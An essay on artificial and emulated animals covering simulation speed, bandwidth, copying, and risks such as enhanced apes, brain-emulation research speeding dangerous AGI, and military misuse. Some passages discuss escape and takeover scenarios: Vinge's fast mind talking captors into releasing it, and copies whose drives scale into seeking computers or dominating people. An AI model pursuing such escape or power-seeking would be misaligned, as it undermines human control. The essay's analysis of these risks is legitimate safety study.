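Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that digital minds would be fast, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which is 10 million times faster. If that ratio were the speed-up factor (seconds of brain time simulated per second of computing), an emulated mouse would live a two-year life in about six seconds.

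But a computer can't update a whole brain in one tick. To reach Bostrom's ratio, each of the mouse's 70 million neurons would need its own processor, which would have to do all of that neuron's work in one tick. Real chips have far fewer processing units, which the neurons must share, and these units spend many ticks waiting for data. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post on this mistake, gives figures for Nvidia's A100 chip. Reading from its fastest cache, a small store of data close to the processing units, takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350.

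*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful version of the argument by assuming that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one spike. It concludes that AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person, but adds that the thousand-operation figure isn't a prediction of what simulating a real neuron would take. The calculation is about how fast thinking could be in principle, so it doesn't show how fast an emulated animal would run on chips that people can buy.

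### How fast an emulated mouse could run

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain in real time would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory to hold the changing state of the neurons and synapses. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2 terabytes would take seven chips. If arithmetic were the only limit, those seven chips could run the mouse brain at seven times real-time speed or more.

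The harder limit is moving data in and out of memory. If that alone sets the pace,

speed-up factor = B / (2 × M × r).

B is the amount of data the chips can move per second, M is the memory the brain takes up, and r is how many times the program updates each stored number per second of brain time. The 2 is there because the chip has to read each number and then write it back. If each chip moves 8 terabytes a second, about right for a Blackwell Ultra, seven chips move 56 terabytes a second.

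If the program updates everything once per millisecond, r is 1,000 and the factor is 56 / (2 × 2 × 1,000) = 0.014, so the simulated mouse runs about 71 times slower than a real one. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such programs typically update every 0.1 milliseconds, which would make the simulated mouse about 710 times slower.

An event-driven program needs much less computation because it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Neurons in the mammalian cortex typically fire only a few times a second (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). If neurons across the whole mouse brain average three spikes a second, r, the number of updates per synapse per second, falls from 1,000 to 3.

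| When the program updates the state | Speed-up factor | Compared with a living mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | 0.0014 | about 710 times slower |
| Every millisecond | 0.014 | about 71 times slower |
| At each spike, 5 spikes a second | 2.8 | about 3 times faster |
| At each spike, 3 spikes a second | 4.7 | about 5 times faster |
| At each spike, 1 spike a second | 14 | 14 times faster |

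The event-driven figures are optimistic because they leave out the neurons' own voltages, which take up little memory in a point-neuron model but may still need regular updates. They are also calculated as if a chip could collect scattered data as quickly as it reads an orderly block, which it usually can't. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, tracking the events can use up much of the saving.

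Using more chips would help, because each would simulate a smaller part of the brain and finish sooner. With about 500 chips, the mouse emulation that updates every millisecond would run in real time. But the chips have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. If the same delay applied to the mouse, the chips would have to exchange data at least once every 1.8 milliseconds of brain time. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, the speed-up factor could never exceed 180, however many chips were used. At Bostrom's ratio of 10 million, each exchange would have to finish in 0.18 billionths of a second, in which time light travels about 5 centimetres.

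The largest brain simulations still run slower than real brains. Fudan University's model of the human brain ran between 65 and 119 times slower in tests at different firing rates. Better hardware will help, but memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips, which matter most here, are improving slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that they have grown by factors of 1.6 and 1.4 every two years, while peak arithmetic speed has tripled. At that rate, memory bandwidth would take about 18 years to improve enough to make up a 71-fold slowdown in simulating the same mouse brain on seven future chips.

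Specialised hardware could get there sooner. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons, typically compute only when spikes occur. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons, 16 times as many as a mouse has, but only 128 billion synapses. A mouse would need 560 billion at 8,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for mammals.

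All these numbers depend on how much biological detail the emulation needs. For a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The mouse estimate assumes a level of detail near the low end. It leaves out neuromodulation and long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated mouse couldn't form new memories, however fast the emulation ran.

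Smaller brains are much easier to speed up, but they are also less intelligent. If each fly neuron needed as much memory as a mouse neuron, the whole fly brain would take up about 4 gigabytes, and one chip could in principle run an event-driven version more than 300 times faster than real time. Animats can be faster still, because their networks don't have to reproduce spikes, but they need an environment. If a physics engine simulates the body in real time, it will limit the brain to the same speed.

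### What speed does not buy

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. To show the difference, he imagines a dog's mind on an extremely fast computer and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever give it a human's understanding. He clearly expects not, although he adds that a cleverly rewired dog might be different.

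Bostrom later made a similar distinction. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A fast mouse meets neither definition, because both require at least the abilities of a human mind.

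Speed does help with problems that an animal could eventually solve by trial and error. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A mouse with a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a latch on each attempt has a 63% chance of opening it within a thousand attempts. Running the mouse five times faster gets it through those attempts in a fifth of the time, provided that the latch is simulated too. But more attempts don't help if the mouse has no chance of succeeding, as when it tries to prove a theorem. To do better than chance, the mouse also has to remember what it has tried.

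Vinge believed that a fast mind of human quality would be hard to contain. He imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and was confident that within some years of his own time he could devise advice that would get him released. This would require understanding the masters, so a dog sped up by the same amount would have the extra time but could not use it to escape in this way.

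A fast brain in a physical body is also limited by the speed of physical processes. A cup dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. To a brain running 1,000 times faster than a biological one, that would seem like seven and a half minutes, plenty of time to decide to catch it. But a robot arm can't move 1,000 times faster just because its controller runs faster. If a robot rat spends 50 minutes of an hour-long search crawling through rubble and 10 minutes choosing where to go, even an infinitely fast brain would save only those 10 minutes. The writer Kevin Kelly makes the same objection to hopes that faster human thought would bring very rapid progress. He thinks slower processes would soon hold progress up, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

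Speeding up the brain could make the body work worse. An animal's nervous system evolved to suit the weight of its limbs and the delay before it senses their movement. If a copied nerve cord ran five times too fast, it would signal the next step while the leg was still in the air. The builder could run the circuits that control movement at their natural speed and speed up only the rest, but then the timing of the two parts would no longer match.

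### How fast people and computers communicate

People communicate far more slowly than computers. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For example, an expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Other skills give similar results.

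| Activity or channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (2018 record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech (17 languages) | 39 |
| High-quality video stream | 8 million |
| A good home internet connection | 100 million |
| Largest reported network inside a Google data centre | 13 quadrillion |

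The video figure comes from Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, and the data centre figure from Zanichelli and colleagues. Speech looks faster than typing partly because researchers measure it differently. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech but about 13 for the words.

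On these figures, a home internet connection is 10 million times faster than a typist. A network that carried a trillion bits a second could send a 2-terabyte mouse brain (16 trillion bits) in 16 seconds, whereas a person reading it aloud at 39 bits a second would need about 13,000 years. People can't easily close this gap by connecting their brains to computers. According to *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's announcement of Zheng and Meister's work, their results suggest we would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through such an interface.

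However, the human and network figures measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not slight differences in how hard. A network's rate counts every bit, including those that make no difference to anyone. A film streams at 8 million bits a second, yet Zheng and Meister say that the viewer will never take in more than 10 of those bits each second. A fair comparison between an emulated mouse and a typist would count only the bits received from another mouse that changed what the emulated mouse did next. No one has measured this, and for an unmodified mouse there is no reason to expect millions a second.

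The 10-bit limit is also contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who say that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. In their view, controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of the information that passes through a person. If so, machines would have a much smaller advantage over people in catching a ball than in dictating a letter, and catching a ball is closer to what animals do well.

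### Why a fast link does not let two brains share what they know

Sending everything that happens in a mouse's brain to another computer would be easy. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits and that a typical cortical neuron sends about 10 bits a second. At that rate, all 70 million neurons would send 700 million bits a second, which a fast office network can carry. It would be harder for the receiving brain to make use of the information.

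Two brains that learned separately store what they know in different places. In one mouse, a certain group of neurons may respond to the smell of cheese, while the corresponding group in another mouse responds to something else or doesn't exist. Copying the first mouse's activity into the second would therefore activate neurons that represent different things. Engineers might be able to train a translator between the two brains, but they would need many examples of both mice experiencing the same thing, and some of what one mouse knows may have no counterpart in the other.

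If one of several identical copies of an artificial mouse strengthens a few synapses when it learns to avoid a trap, the program can make the same changes in all the others. But the copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. Suppose two copies each have two neurons that don't yet respond to anything specific. One copy meets a cat and then finds cheese, so its first neuron comes to respond to cats and its second to cheese. The other copy finds the cheese first, so its first neuron comes to respond to cheese and its second to cats. If the program averages the two sets of synapses, both neurons in the merged mouse will respond at half strength to both things, and the mouse won't be able to use them to tell a cat from cheese.

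Merging the copies frequently could stop them from diverging. Something like this already works for animats. The 2024 virtual rat practised as 4,000 copies at once, all training the same network. If each copy ran no faster than real time, together they would gather about 22 years of practice in two days. An emulated animal would be harder to train this way, because a brain's learning rules evolved to change that brain in response to its own experience. Nobody knows whether the brain would still work after thousands of merges.

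A simpler method is to train one animal and replace all the others with copies of it. A trainer who had taught one emulated dog to find people under rubble would have as many trained dogs as the computers could run. The replaced dogs would lose whatever they had learned, but no one would have to merge anything. Living animals and people can't be copied this way, so every new surgeon, for example, has to be trained from the beginning.

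Artificial animals could avoid the matching problem by sending messages instead of brain states, since each animal could interpret a signal with its own senses. But an animal can only send messages about things it has signals for. A mouse can warn of danger or mark its territory, and a faster connection wouldn't let it propose a plan for next week.

### What groups of copies could do

Each extra copy of an emulated brain uses more hardware. Copies whose synapses never change can share one stored set, so adding more takes little extra memory, but copies that learn separately each need their own set. At 2 terabytes each, a thousand emulated mice that learn separately would fill the memory of 7,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. That is about half the number of processors the Fudan team used for its human-scale model, though the Blackwell chips are much more advanced.

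The most developed account of a society of copies is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. In Scientific American's description, uploaded people dominate the world economy, while some biological humans live at its margins on investment income. The magazine calls even this too optimistic, because such capable uploads would probably find a way to take that income too. In both scenarios, the uploads take over because they can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Emulated mice could not do these jobs, even in large numbers, and would have little to sell to each other.

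Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that related copies of a human emulation might form "superorganisms", groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. A copy might accept deletion if thousands of nearly identical copies with the same values would carry on. Human organisations spend a great deal on getting people with different interests to work together, and such copies would avoid this problem. But they would have to understand that they were copies and care about it. Copies of an animal would instead inherit its social behaviour. Male mice defend territories against other males, so a thousand copies of one male might spend much of their time fighting each other.

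Simple animals such as ants can do things together that none of them could do alone. An ant colony can find the shorter of two routes to food without any ant comparing them. Ants lay a scent trail as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. Those that happen to take the shorter route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants, until nearly all of them use it. Each ant passes on very little information, but the system works because evolution has shaped how ants respond to it. Letting ants exchange a billion bits a second would not obviously improve their choice of route.

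Copies of an animal that doesn't live in colonies would lack such responses. Roundworms, zebrafish, fruit flies and mice, the animals whose brains researchers are closest to copying, don't build anything like an ants' nest, and connecting a million of their brains wouldn't make them build one. A designer could try to evolve useful signals in animats, as Ecotwin evolves reflexes, but those signals would be new rather than copied from an animal.

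Larger groups also aren't always faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that companies, governments and academic fields seem to move slowly compared with the people in them. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described many text-trained agents coordinating by message. However, those agents already shared a language and had learned from human writing how people divide up work.

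### Where an artificial animal would beat people

Artificial animals would probably outperform people first in reaction speed. If a living animal takes 100 milliseconds to respond to a threat, a copy running five times faster would need 20, plus the time taken by its camera and motors. People usually need about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on. The advantage would be largest in a simulated world or on a computer network, where nothing heavy has to move.

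An artificial animal could also keep watch for longer than a person. People who monitor a screen for hours start to miss things. An accurate emulation of an animal would get tired too, but its owner could save a copy when it was rested and alert, and go back to that copy every hour. The animal would then forget the last hour each time, unless the owner had found a way to keep what it learned.

Copying an emulated animal would let its owner control many bodies at once. A person can closely steer one drone, or perhaps a few. A thousand copies of an emulated fly or bird could each fly a drone, avoiding branches and recovering from gusts as the living animal does. This is the most plausible way for artificial animals to do something that people can't, because it requires only the animal's existing abilities and copying, which computers do well.

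But ordinary software already has some of these advantages. An airbag reacts much faster than any mouse, and a smoke alarm monitors the air continuously. An artificial animal would be worth using only where the task also needs an animal's skill at recognising things and moving through messy surroundings. Even there, it would have to compete with systems trained for that one task, which don't have drives such as hunger or a sex drive.

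Speed, copying and fast networks would not give an artificial animal language, mathematics or the ability to plan years ahead. Someone could connect an emulated mouse to a language model and use the pair to negotiate a contract, but the ability to negotiate would come from the language model. To get those abilities from the animal itself, researchers would have to change its brain, and the argument from speed doesn't specify what to change.

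## How artificial animals could endanger people

An emulated animal could do only what the living animal can, so the danger to people would come mostly from how others used it or the research behind it. Someone might enhance an emulated animal until it became more capable than a person. Others might use what researchers learn from copying brains to build a dangerous brain-inspired AI. People might also use artificial animals as weapons, even without enhancing them.

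### The "open source" ape

Brad Templeton, who then chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets* (2001) that the first minds to surpass ours might be enhanced apes. He expected researchers to try brain emulation on animals first, as they usually do with new procedures, starting with simpler animals and working up to chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest relatives. He was fairly certain that they would copy apes several years before people, because neither law nor scientific ethics would let them copy a person until the method had worked repeatedly on apes. He thought this would apply even to copying the dead, since many would regard the copy as a human being with rights.

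His scenario then goes as follows:

1. Researchers emulate a chimpanzee and show that it acts and remembers like the original.
2. They publish the emulation, so that anyone can experiment on this "open source" ape.
3. Experimenters change the parts of its brain that differ most from ours, and copy details from scans of human brains.
4. They run many altered versions at high speed and keep the changes that work.
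5. One version reaches human intelligence, perhaps after people have brought it up like a child, and takes over the research on itself.

Very few people could take part using today's hardware. An emulated mouse would fill the memory of about seven of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and a chimpanzee has roughly 400 times as many neurons as a mouse. If each neuron needs the same amount of memory, one emulated chimpanzee would need about 2,800 chips, and a thousand would need about 2.8 million. Templeton imagined running a thousand experiments, each covering years of an ape's life, in perhaps a single day. To fit even one year into a day, the emulation would have to run 365 times faster than a living ape. An optimistic estimate for an emulated mouse on seven chips is about five times the speed of a living mouse. His scenario therefore needs far better computers as well as an emulated ape.

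It also depends on what separates chimpanzees from people. Templeton says that a chimpanzee's brain has every component a human brain has, and that ours mainly has larger structures and more connections. If so, experimenters would have a fairly short list of changes to try. Some experiments on living animals suggest that small changes can help. The Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Animal uplift’* (2018) reports that mice with the human version of FOXP2, a gene linked to learning and speech, learned routes through mazes faster, and that brain implants raised monkeys' scores on intelligence tests. But these animals only got better at things that mice and monkeys can already do.

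*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) calls the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans a "zero-to-one difference", partly because only humans have symbolic language. On this view, an enhanced chimpanzee might get better at many things without getting closer to human abilities until someone found the change that makes language possible. Vinding also argues that a step of this kind can't happen twice. That is somewhat reassuring, because an ape that acquired language would have taken the same step humans did, and wouldn't necessarily get as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees. It could still be as dangerous as a hostile person, and more so if it ran fast or in many copies.

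### McCluskey's uploaded bonobos

Peter McCluskey gives a more cautious version in *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), a post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He supposes that an emulated bonobo takes one to ten years to reach human-level ability. He finds this plausible, but says he chose it mainly because it illustrates a risk that people could reduce. The danger lies in the period between the first emulated bonobo and the first emulated human. That period could be long if governments restrict human emulation, either to protect the people whose brains would be scanned or because they fear that emulated workers would drive down wages.

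McCluskey estimates at least a 20% chance that a human-level mind derived from a bonobo would improve at least as quickly as a human who was uploaded later. This estimate assumes that someone has already raised a bonobo to human level, so it isn't the chance of a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that researchers emulate bonobos well before people and, if they do, a 20% chance that someone raises one to human level in the meantime. The chance of all three is then at least 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2%. Even then, the bonobo would need a reason to harm people and the means to do it.

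He gives two reasons for the 20%. The first is that emulations could connect easily to other software, which would help them learn new skills faster than living brains do. The second is his view that bonobos have minds about as general-purpose as ours, with near-human language ability. His evidence for the language ability is Kanzi, a bonobo who responded to spoken instructions. Project Syndicate's *Of Apes and Men* explains that this evidence is weaker than it looks because such tests don't show that Kanzi understood grammar. When asked to carry a straw, Kanzi picked it up, but he needed to know only the words "carry" and "straw", since a straw can't carry an ape.

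McCluskey's main doubt about his own case is that a bonobo's small brain might limit its intelligence. Brain size correlates modestly with IQ, and the limit would be hard to overcome if many useful neurons can't easily be added to an existing mind. He therefore concentrates on smaller changes, including faster hardware, social pressures like those that raised human IQ scores in the twentieth century, and a kind of selective breeding in which someone copies the smartest emulations with slight alterations and keeps the best.

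A simple model shows how far such breeding might go. Random changes to a brain usually do harm, so suppose that they lower a copy's score on some test by m points on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the breeder makes N copies and keeps the best one, the expected gain in each round is about

gain = s × z(N) − m,

where z(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N copies typically beats the average. For 1,000 copies, z is about 3.2. If m and s are both 1 point, each round gains 2.2 points, and an improvement of 100 points takes about 45 rounds. If testing the copies takes a year of their lives and they run five times faster than a living ape, the whole process takes about nine years, just inside McCluskey's range.

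These numbers are invented. The model assumes that helpful changes never run out and that the test measures what the breeder wants. Selecting for high puzzle scores might produce a bonobo that is good at puzzles and little else. Each round would also produce hundreds of damaged copies, which would be a serious wrong if they could suffer.

Someone would need a reason to enhance the animals. McCluskey thinks medical researchers would have little reason to make an emulated bonobo smarter, but armies might, as might video game makers who want interesting characters or financial companies looking for patterns in their data. He doesn't think any one of these is especially likely, but he thinks the risks add up. For example, if five independent uses each had a 5% chance of leading someone to enhance the animals, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

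McCluskey considers emulated mice much less risky, because he expects researchers to emulate a bonobo soon after a mouse, leaving little time to enhance the mouse. That timeline now looks too optimistic. The jump from a mouse to an ape is almost as large as the jump from a fruit fly to a mouse, and researchers have mapped the fly's brain but are still years away from mapping the mouse's. An emulated mouse might therefore be available for a long time before anyone emulates an ape. McCluskey was unsure himself. He had the impression that many people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, worried about uploaded mice, and he had no strong evidence that he was wiser than they were.

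### Whether brain research helps others build dangerous AI

An unenhanced emulated mouse might also be dangerous if the research behind it helped others build AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum, argues this in detail. Its author thinks an accurate emulation of a human would be very good for humanity, because it could make itself more intelligent and then help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. According to the essay, the danger comes from partial emulations, which researchers would have long before they could copy a whole human brain. These reproduce only some of the features that make brains powerful. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as one.

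AI companies could combine these parts with their own methods. The essay assumes that superhuman AI built this way would probably wipe out humanity. Solving nearly all the problems of brain emulation would therefore be good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be bad, and most projects that made progress would end up in that range.

*Artificial Animals* also raises a concern about using training to fill gaps in what researchers can measure, as Lappalainen and colleagues did in their model of the fly's visual system. It is easier to find a part that works than one that works the way the brain does. An emulation of a human built partly by training might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift away as its artificial learning rules took over. It could become very capable while losing the human values that were the reason for copying a person.

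In the discussion below the essay, one commenter claims that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replies that the danger comes from other people, who could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it like any other AI system while the original project was still working towards a human brain. Researchers would create the same opportunity with each larger animal they copied.

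For this to happen, researchers would first have to build a cortex that can learn, and they would have to work out how to connect new neurons to it. Other people would also need access to the emulation or the methods behind it. McCluskey doubts that biological intelligence is simple enough for an emulated mouse to lead quickly to human-level AI. The essay, whose author isn't a neuroscientist, acknowledges that many of these opinions are recent and that partial emulations may be harder for others to exploit than it assumes.

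The commenter also points out that AI companies are already making rapid progress without brain emulation. On this view, a leak would hardly matter now, and brain emulation would be the safest alternative to fund if governments banned AGI research. The author replies that brain emulation would then be AGI research that the ban had missed. Both have a point, because a leaked emulation of a mouse cortex would probably make little difference while text-trained AI keeps improving this quickly, but could be one of the most important advances available during a long ban.

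Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg were less pessimistic in their 2013 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer. Computers have become much faster since then, so some of the advantage of an early start is gone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, and that they aren't obviously more trustworthy.

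### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes thinks mapping brains would make AI safer. His argument relies on dividing the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, learns how the world works and how to get things done. The steering system, which is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives.

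In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that researchers should try to understand the steering system before the cortex's learning algorithm. Otherwise, people could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He says neuroscience is going in the wrong order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning system.

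Byrnes expects a connectome to help much more with steering than with learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and neuroscientists have already published a great many papers on how the cortex works. The steering system is a collection of circuits with different jobs, so mapping all of them would help more. In his comments on the essay, Byrnes says the system has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

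The recent model of learning in the elephantnose fish is evidence against his view, because its builders relied partly on a wiring map. However, the circuit they modelled is in the fish's hindbrain, and the same approach may not work as well in the cortex.

Byrnes and the essay's author agree that a project to emulate a whole human would produce dangerous knowledge along the way. They disagree about projects that only map brains, and about how much extra risk is worth taking. Byrnes would accept a small chance of bringing AGI forward in return for a good chance of learning how to make it safe. The author replies that people in AI safety have often made this kind of trade with bad results, and that funders can't reliably tell the good projects from the bad ones. Byrnes thinks this history justifies suspicion, but that each proposal should still be judged on its merits.

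In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose the kind of project Byrnes wants. They ask the US government for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the wiring of these brains to look for the circuits behind the animals' social behaviour, and AI developers might use those circuits to guide how they design rewards.

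The budget looks too small, because it allows $30 million for each brain, less than a third of Schons's already optimistic estimate of $100 million for a mouse. It also depends on techniques from E11 Bio, which Payne runs. Byrnes acknowledges that even a perfect map would not show which cells make an animal kind, so researchers would still have to run experiments afterwards. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. If they do, we may learn little from voles about making AI care for people.

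Mineault and colleagues consider a wider range of ideas in their 2024 research roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Besides models of brains and bodies, they discuss training AI on recordings of brain activity and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks. Some of this work could help make AI safer even if nobody ever completes an emulation.

### Military use and theft

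People could do harm with artificial animals long before anyone enhanced one to human level. For example, an army could use copies of an emulated fly to control small drones. Animats might be ready for such uses much sooner than emulations, since the virtual fly trained by imitation already flies without a copied brain.

However, most of an animal's brain would be useless to an army, and some of it would cause problems. A copied bird would recognise food, mates and predators, but it couldn't tell a soldier from a farmer. It might flee from a loud noise or chase something that looked like prey. An army would have to add software to choose targets, and much of the danger would then come from that software.

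Theft could put an artificial animal in the hands of people who ignore any rules its makers follow. McCluskey worries about irresponsible people breaking into the computers that run emulations and stealing copies. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft, and there would be no reliable way to get every copy back. The thieves would also need hardware to run the copies. A small company could afford the seven chips needed for a mouse but not the 2,800 needed for an ape, so the least capable animals would be the easiest to misuse.

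Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger of emulation depends largely on computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, emulation should be fairly safe, and open research would make it safer. If attackers can easily take computers over, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and open research might make matters worse.

### What an artificial animal would want

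A more intelligent animal would not automatically want what we want. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares the steering system to an AI's reward function, the part of a program that scores what happens. If the reward for MuZero, a game-playing program, were always zero, it would make random moves forever. It would never start to fight for justice, because nothing in it would make justice rewarding.

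Byrnes supports this with research on rodents, in which some small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control aggression and others control parenting and sociability. He expects the same is true of people. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject his sharp division because they think evolution also built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, an animal's drives may be harder to find and replace than Byrnes suggests.

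An accurate emulation would inherit the animal's drives, while the builder of an animat has to choose or evolve them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), Byrnes discusses a similar choice between "controlled" AGI, whose designers would choose its goals, and "social-instinct" AGI, which would have drives like those behind human kindness. An enhanced chimpanzee would be closer to social-instinct AGI, but with a chimpanzee's social instincts.

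People who understood an emulation could also give it new drives. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes says he would prefer an emulation that nobody could alter without breaking it, but he doesn't think this is achievable. If people understood the emulation, someone could add ten times as many neurons to the cortex and replace all the normal drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price.

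Even a drive that works well in nature might cause trouble in a system that can copy itself. Take a male mouse's drive to hold territory. Suppose that an area A is worth bA to him, while the effort of patrolling and defending it is cA², because each extra patch is harder to cover than the last. He does best when

A = b/(2c).

Beyond this point, a larger territory does him more harm than good. He doesn't need a separate instinct to make him stop, because he can be in only one place at a time.

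Now suppose that n copies cooperate and each guards an equal share. Their total cost is n × c(A/n)², or cA²/n, so the best area for the group is

A = nb/(2c).

If one mouse does best with 100 square metres, a thousand cooperating copies would do best with 100,000. Each copy has the same drive as the original, but the total area they seek has no limit if they can keep copying themselves. Instead of land, a computer program might seek more computers to run on, which people also want to use.

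Status is harder to share, because only one member of a group can be at the top. If a thousand copies of an ambitious ape all wanted that place, at least 999 would not get it. They might fight each other, or unite and try to dominate some other group, such as people.

An ordinary emulated mouse would do none of this. Its territorial drive responds to things like the smell of other males, and it does not know that it is running on a computer. Copies of a real male mouse would also be more likely to fight each other than to cooperate. The drive would threaten people only if someone enhanced the mouse until it could connect territory with computers, and if the mouse had some way to acquire them.

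The animal's ability to plan matters as much as its drives. Byrnes says AI systems tend to seek power when they care about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because power gained now will be useful later. Most of a mouse's concerns are much more immediate. But an experimenter trying only to improve an emulated mouse's memory and planning could give it a reason to gather resources without changing its drives.

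Marblestone and Payne list bonding, parenting and play among the drives that make mammals broadly sociable. These drives are good candidates to build into a safer artificial animal, although each could also go wrong.

| Drive | How it might help | How it might cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | The animal protects people it has bonded with | It obeys its owner against everyone else |
| Parenting | It cares for those weaker than itself | It controls people "for their own good", or attacks to protect its copies |
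| Play | It learns to hold back so that others don't get hurt | It treats serious situations as a game |
| Fear | It avoids risky actions | It attacks when it feels trapped |
| Status | It accepts people as leaders | It challenges them once it is stronger |
| Territory | It guards the area that people assign to it | It keeps people away from things they need |

Attachment is probably the most useful of these, but animals become attached to particular individuals. A guard dog can love its family and still bite the postman. An artificial animal that bonded only with its owner would be safe for the owner but might not be safe for other people.

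### Domestication as a model

People live fairly safely with dogs, even though dogs can hurt them. *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (Godin-Dubois, Weissl and colleagues, 2024) suggests developing AI that could live with people in a similar way. Its creatures would be robots or virtual animals that can sustain themselves. They would be harmless and useful, like pets, but wouldn't write poems or win online games. People would learn to trust them through a long history of helpful behaviour. The paper presents such creatures as a step towards an AGI that lives in partnership with people.

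They would develop each creature in four stages:

1. A program evolves bodies and controllers in a simulation, and the creatures may also learn there.
2. The program selects those that perform well, look after themselves and learn quickly.
3. A person who might live or work with a creature chooses among them.
4. Builders print and assemble a few of the chosen ones, which go on learning among people. The results guide the next round of evolution.

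Godin-Dubois and colleagues say this resembles domestication at a much faster pace. The speed makes it practical but conflicts with their belief that trust takes time. If a new generation appears every week, people can't watch one for years before breeding from it. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't report whether people came to trust such creatures or whether the creatures deserved it.

A chimpanzee that behaves well can still be dangerous. Travis, a pet chimpanzee, nearly killed a woman named Charla Nash. The researcher Brian Hare, discussing the case in PBS's *The Science Behind Why Chimps Are Not Pets* (2009), explained that domestic animals differ biologically from wild ones, partly because their bodies respond less strongly to stress. Khan's *Genetic closeness != behavioral closeness* quotes another writer's warning that anyone who keeps a chimpanzee long enough will lose control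 of it. Raising one animal in a human home does not domesticate it, and an emulated chimpanzee would start with a wild animal's brain. Emulating a dog would avoid this problem, though a dog is further from human intelligence.

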